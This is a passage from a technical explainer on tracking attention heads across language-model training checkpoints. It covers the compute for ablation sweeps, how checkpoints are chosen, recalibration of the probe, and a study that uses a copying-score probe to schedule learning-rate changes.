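passes, about 7% as many. On the GPU assumed earlier, this is roughly 3.3 hours of work for one ability, compared with 45. With $H$ heads, $C$ checkpoints and sweeps at $k$ of them, the share is

$$\frac{C + k(H+1)}{C(H+1)} = \frac{1}{H+1} + \frac{k}{C}$$

The fingerprints account for 0.8% and the sweeps for 6.5%, so skipping the fingerprints saves almost nothing. Each additional sweep adds about 0.65 percentage points. Mixture-of-experts models need more resources, since Xu found that each OLMoE checkpoint took roughly twice the resources to analyse as an OLMo 1B checkpoint.

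A complete plan also needs random controls and follow-up. Xu recommends at least five random groups when a control gives a large or surprising result, so the plan below allows for ten from the start.

| Part of the plan | Passes, or equivalent compute |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint at 154 checkpoints | 154 |
| Single-head sweeps at 10 checkpoints | 1,290 |
| Ten random groups at each of the 10 | 100 |
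| Tracing five unexpected heads back to their onset | 40 |
| Finetuning and testing a copy of each of the 10 | about 600 |
| Total | about 2,180 |

The total is still about 11% of the passes needed to sweep every checkpoint. It doesn't include tests for pairs of heads that can compensate for each other's removal. To test for those pairs, the researcher has to remove suspected heads together, ideally starting with the final checkpoint.

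#### Choosing the ten checkpoints

There is no established rule for choosing the ten, but they should serve different purposes. A reasonable division is:

| Checkpoints to sweep | Number | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| The last that fails the output test and the first that passes | 2 | Which heads begin to matter at the onset |
| Either side of the largest jump in the fingerprint | 2 | Whether the jump affects the ability |
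| Midway between the onset and the end | 1 | Whether other heads have taken over |
| The final checkpoint | 1 | The finished circuit |
| Random choices | 4 | What the fingerprint missed |

If the jump in the fingerprint coincides with the onset, the second pair can move later in the run. Before the onset, accuracy is too low to show any damage, so the first sweep has to measure log-probability.

The random checkpoints are essential because the others are all chosen using signals the researcher already has. If the fingerprint misses an important head, sweeps at the fingerprint's jumps may miss it too. The researcher should draw the random checkpoints before looking at any results, so that the results can't influence the choice.

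Only 11 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, so four checkpoints chosen at random would include any of them only 26% of the time. It is better to draw one checkpoint from the first 3,000 steps and three from the rest of the run.

Suppose the fingerprint misses a head that becomes important halfway through that later part and stays important. The chance that at least one of the three random sweeps falls after the change is 88% ($1 - 0.5^3$). If the head matters for only a tenth of that part, the chance that at least one sweep falls within that time is 27% ($1 - 0.9^3$). So random sweeps are good at finding lasting changes but will miss many brief ones.

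Once a sweep has identified such a head, finding when it became important takes little compute. The researcher removes only that head and runs the same binary search as for an ability, which takes at most eight passes if the head stayed important from then on. The fingerprint passes already provide the intact model's scores for comparison.

During a live run, researchers can't know in advance where the onset will fall, so they need to keep copies of the weights as training proceeds. A copy of a one-billion-parameter model takes about 2 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so 154 copies take about 300 gigabytes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same number of copies would take about 22 terabytes. One solution is to save checkpoints at wide intervals and save more often whenever a fingerprint changes quickly. A false alarm wastes only some storage, so even an unreliable probe can be useful for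 deciding when to save extra checkpoints.

#### When to recalibrate

Each sweep lets the researcher check the fingerprint's ranking against the measured effects. If the ranking misses important heads, the researcher can lower the threshold or lengthen the list, but should test the new setting on a checkpoint that wasn't used to choose it. Otherwise, the setting may fit noise in one sweep.

After the onset of induction, the noise floor in Pythia 1B was stable enough to use a single threshold. Anyone who wants to detect an onset should also measure the noise in the untrained network and at a few very early checkpoints.

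Even with a stable threshold, the list of heads needs updating at each checkpoint. A different threshold wouldn't avoid this. Xu tried thresholds from 30 to 100, and the overlap between the early and final induction circuits stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

The threshold needs rechecking after any change that could affect the scores, such as a different test length, a longer context or a new mixture of training data. A forecasting rule also needs rechecking after a change in learning rate or batch size, since both altered the gap between alarm and onset in Howe's experiments.

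### A probe that changes the training run

The plan above uses probes only to decide where to look. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use one in *Learning Less Is More* to change the training. They argue that the upper layers of some transformers settle on sharp attention patterns too early, while the lower layers are still changing the features those patterns depend on. To prevent this, they cut the learning rate of the query and key weights in the upper half of the layers to a quarter of its normal value and train everything else at the normal rate.

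A copying score decides when to restore the normal rate. Wherever a token repeats, the score measures how much attention the heads in the lower half of the layers give to its nearest earlier occurrence, averaged over heads and positions. It is therefore a duplicate-token score and doesn't measure induction directly. The rule has four parts:

1. The rate stays low for at least the first 3% of training.
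2. After that, the release comes once the score has been at least 0.005 for three evaluations in a row.
3. If this hasn't happened by 12% of training, the release comes anyway.
4. The rate then returns to normal gradually, over 1% of the training steps.

The limits at 3% and 12% are a sensible precaution for any trigger of this kind, because they ensure that a premature or missing signal can shift the release only within a narrow part of the run.

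The method improved a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Over three seeds, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 26.80 to 26.30, and the model reached the ordinary run's final loss with 13% fewer tokens. The average score on seven benchmarks rose by 0.4 percentage points. In a model with 700 million parameters, perplexity fell by 0.13 and the reduction in tokens was about 8%.

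Ablations support the explanation. Zhu and colleagues set the queries and keys in the upper half to zero after 3% of training. This raised perplexity by 82 in an ordinary run but by only 0.35 in a run with the reduced rate, so the second model did not yet depend on them. Halving the learning rate of the whole model made the final perplexity much worse, so slower training in general doesn't explain the benefit.

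It is much less clear that the probe contributes anything. Zhu and colleagues compared the trigger with releases at fixed times, using one run for each.

| When the normal rate returns | Final perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction at all | 26.74 | – |
| When the copying score triggers it (at 4% of training) | 26.15 | 0.59 |
| At 3% of training | 26.23 | 0.51 |
| At 6% of training | 26.27 | 0.47 |

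A simple timer thus keeps 80% to 87% of the benefit. The remaining difference may be noise, since the improvement from the trigger had a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds.

The trigger also behaved much like a timer. When Zhu and colleagues replayed the rule on recorded scores, requiring one passing evaluation instead of three moved the release to 3%, the earliest time allowed. So the score was already high enough by then, and the wait for three passing evaluations determined the release time. Lowering the threshold to 0.003 made no difference, but raising it to 0.007 delayed the release to 5.5%.

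The threshold may be too low to show that copying has developed. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 1/200, or 0.005, at position 200 of a sequence, and about 0.007 when averaged over all 1,024 positions. Repeated tokens tend to come later in a sequence, which lowers the average, but an untrained head could still score close to 0.005. Recording the score from the first step would show how far it rises above its untrained level.

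Even a perfect trigger would improve many current models only slightly. LLaMA-style models use gated MLPs, which multiply two separate projections of their input, and the method lowered perplexity by only 0.02 in the 270-million-parameter LLaMA-style model. Using a gated MLP in the GPT-style model lowered perplexity from 26.74 to 26.21 without changing the learning rate, nearly as much as the trigger did.
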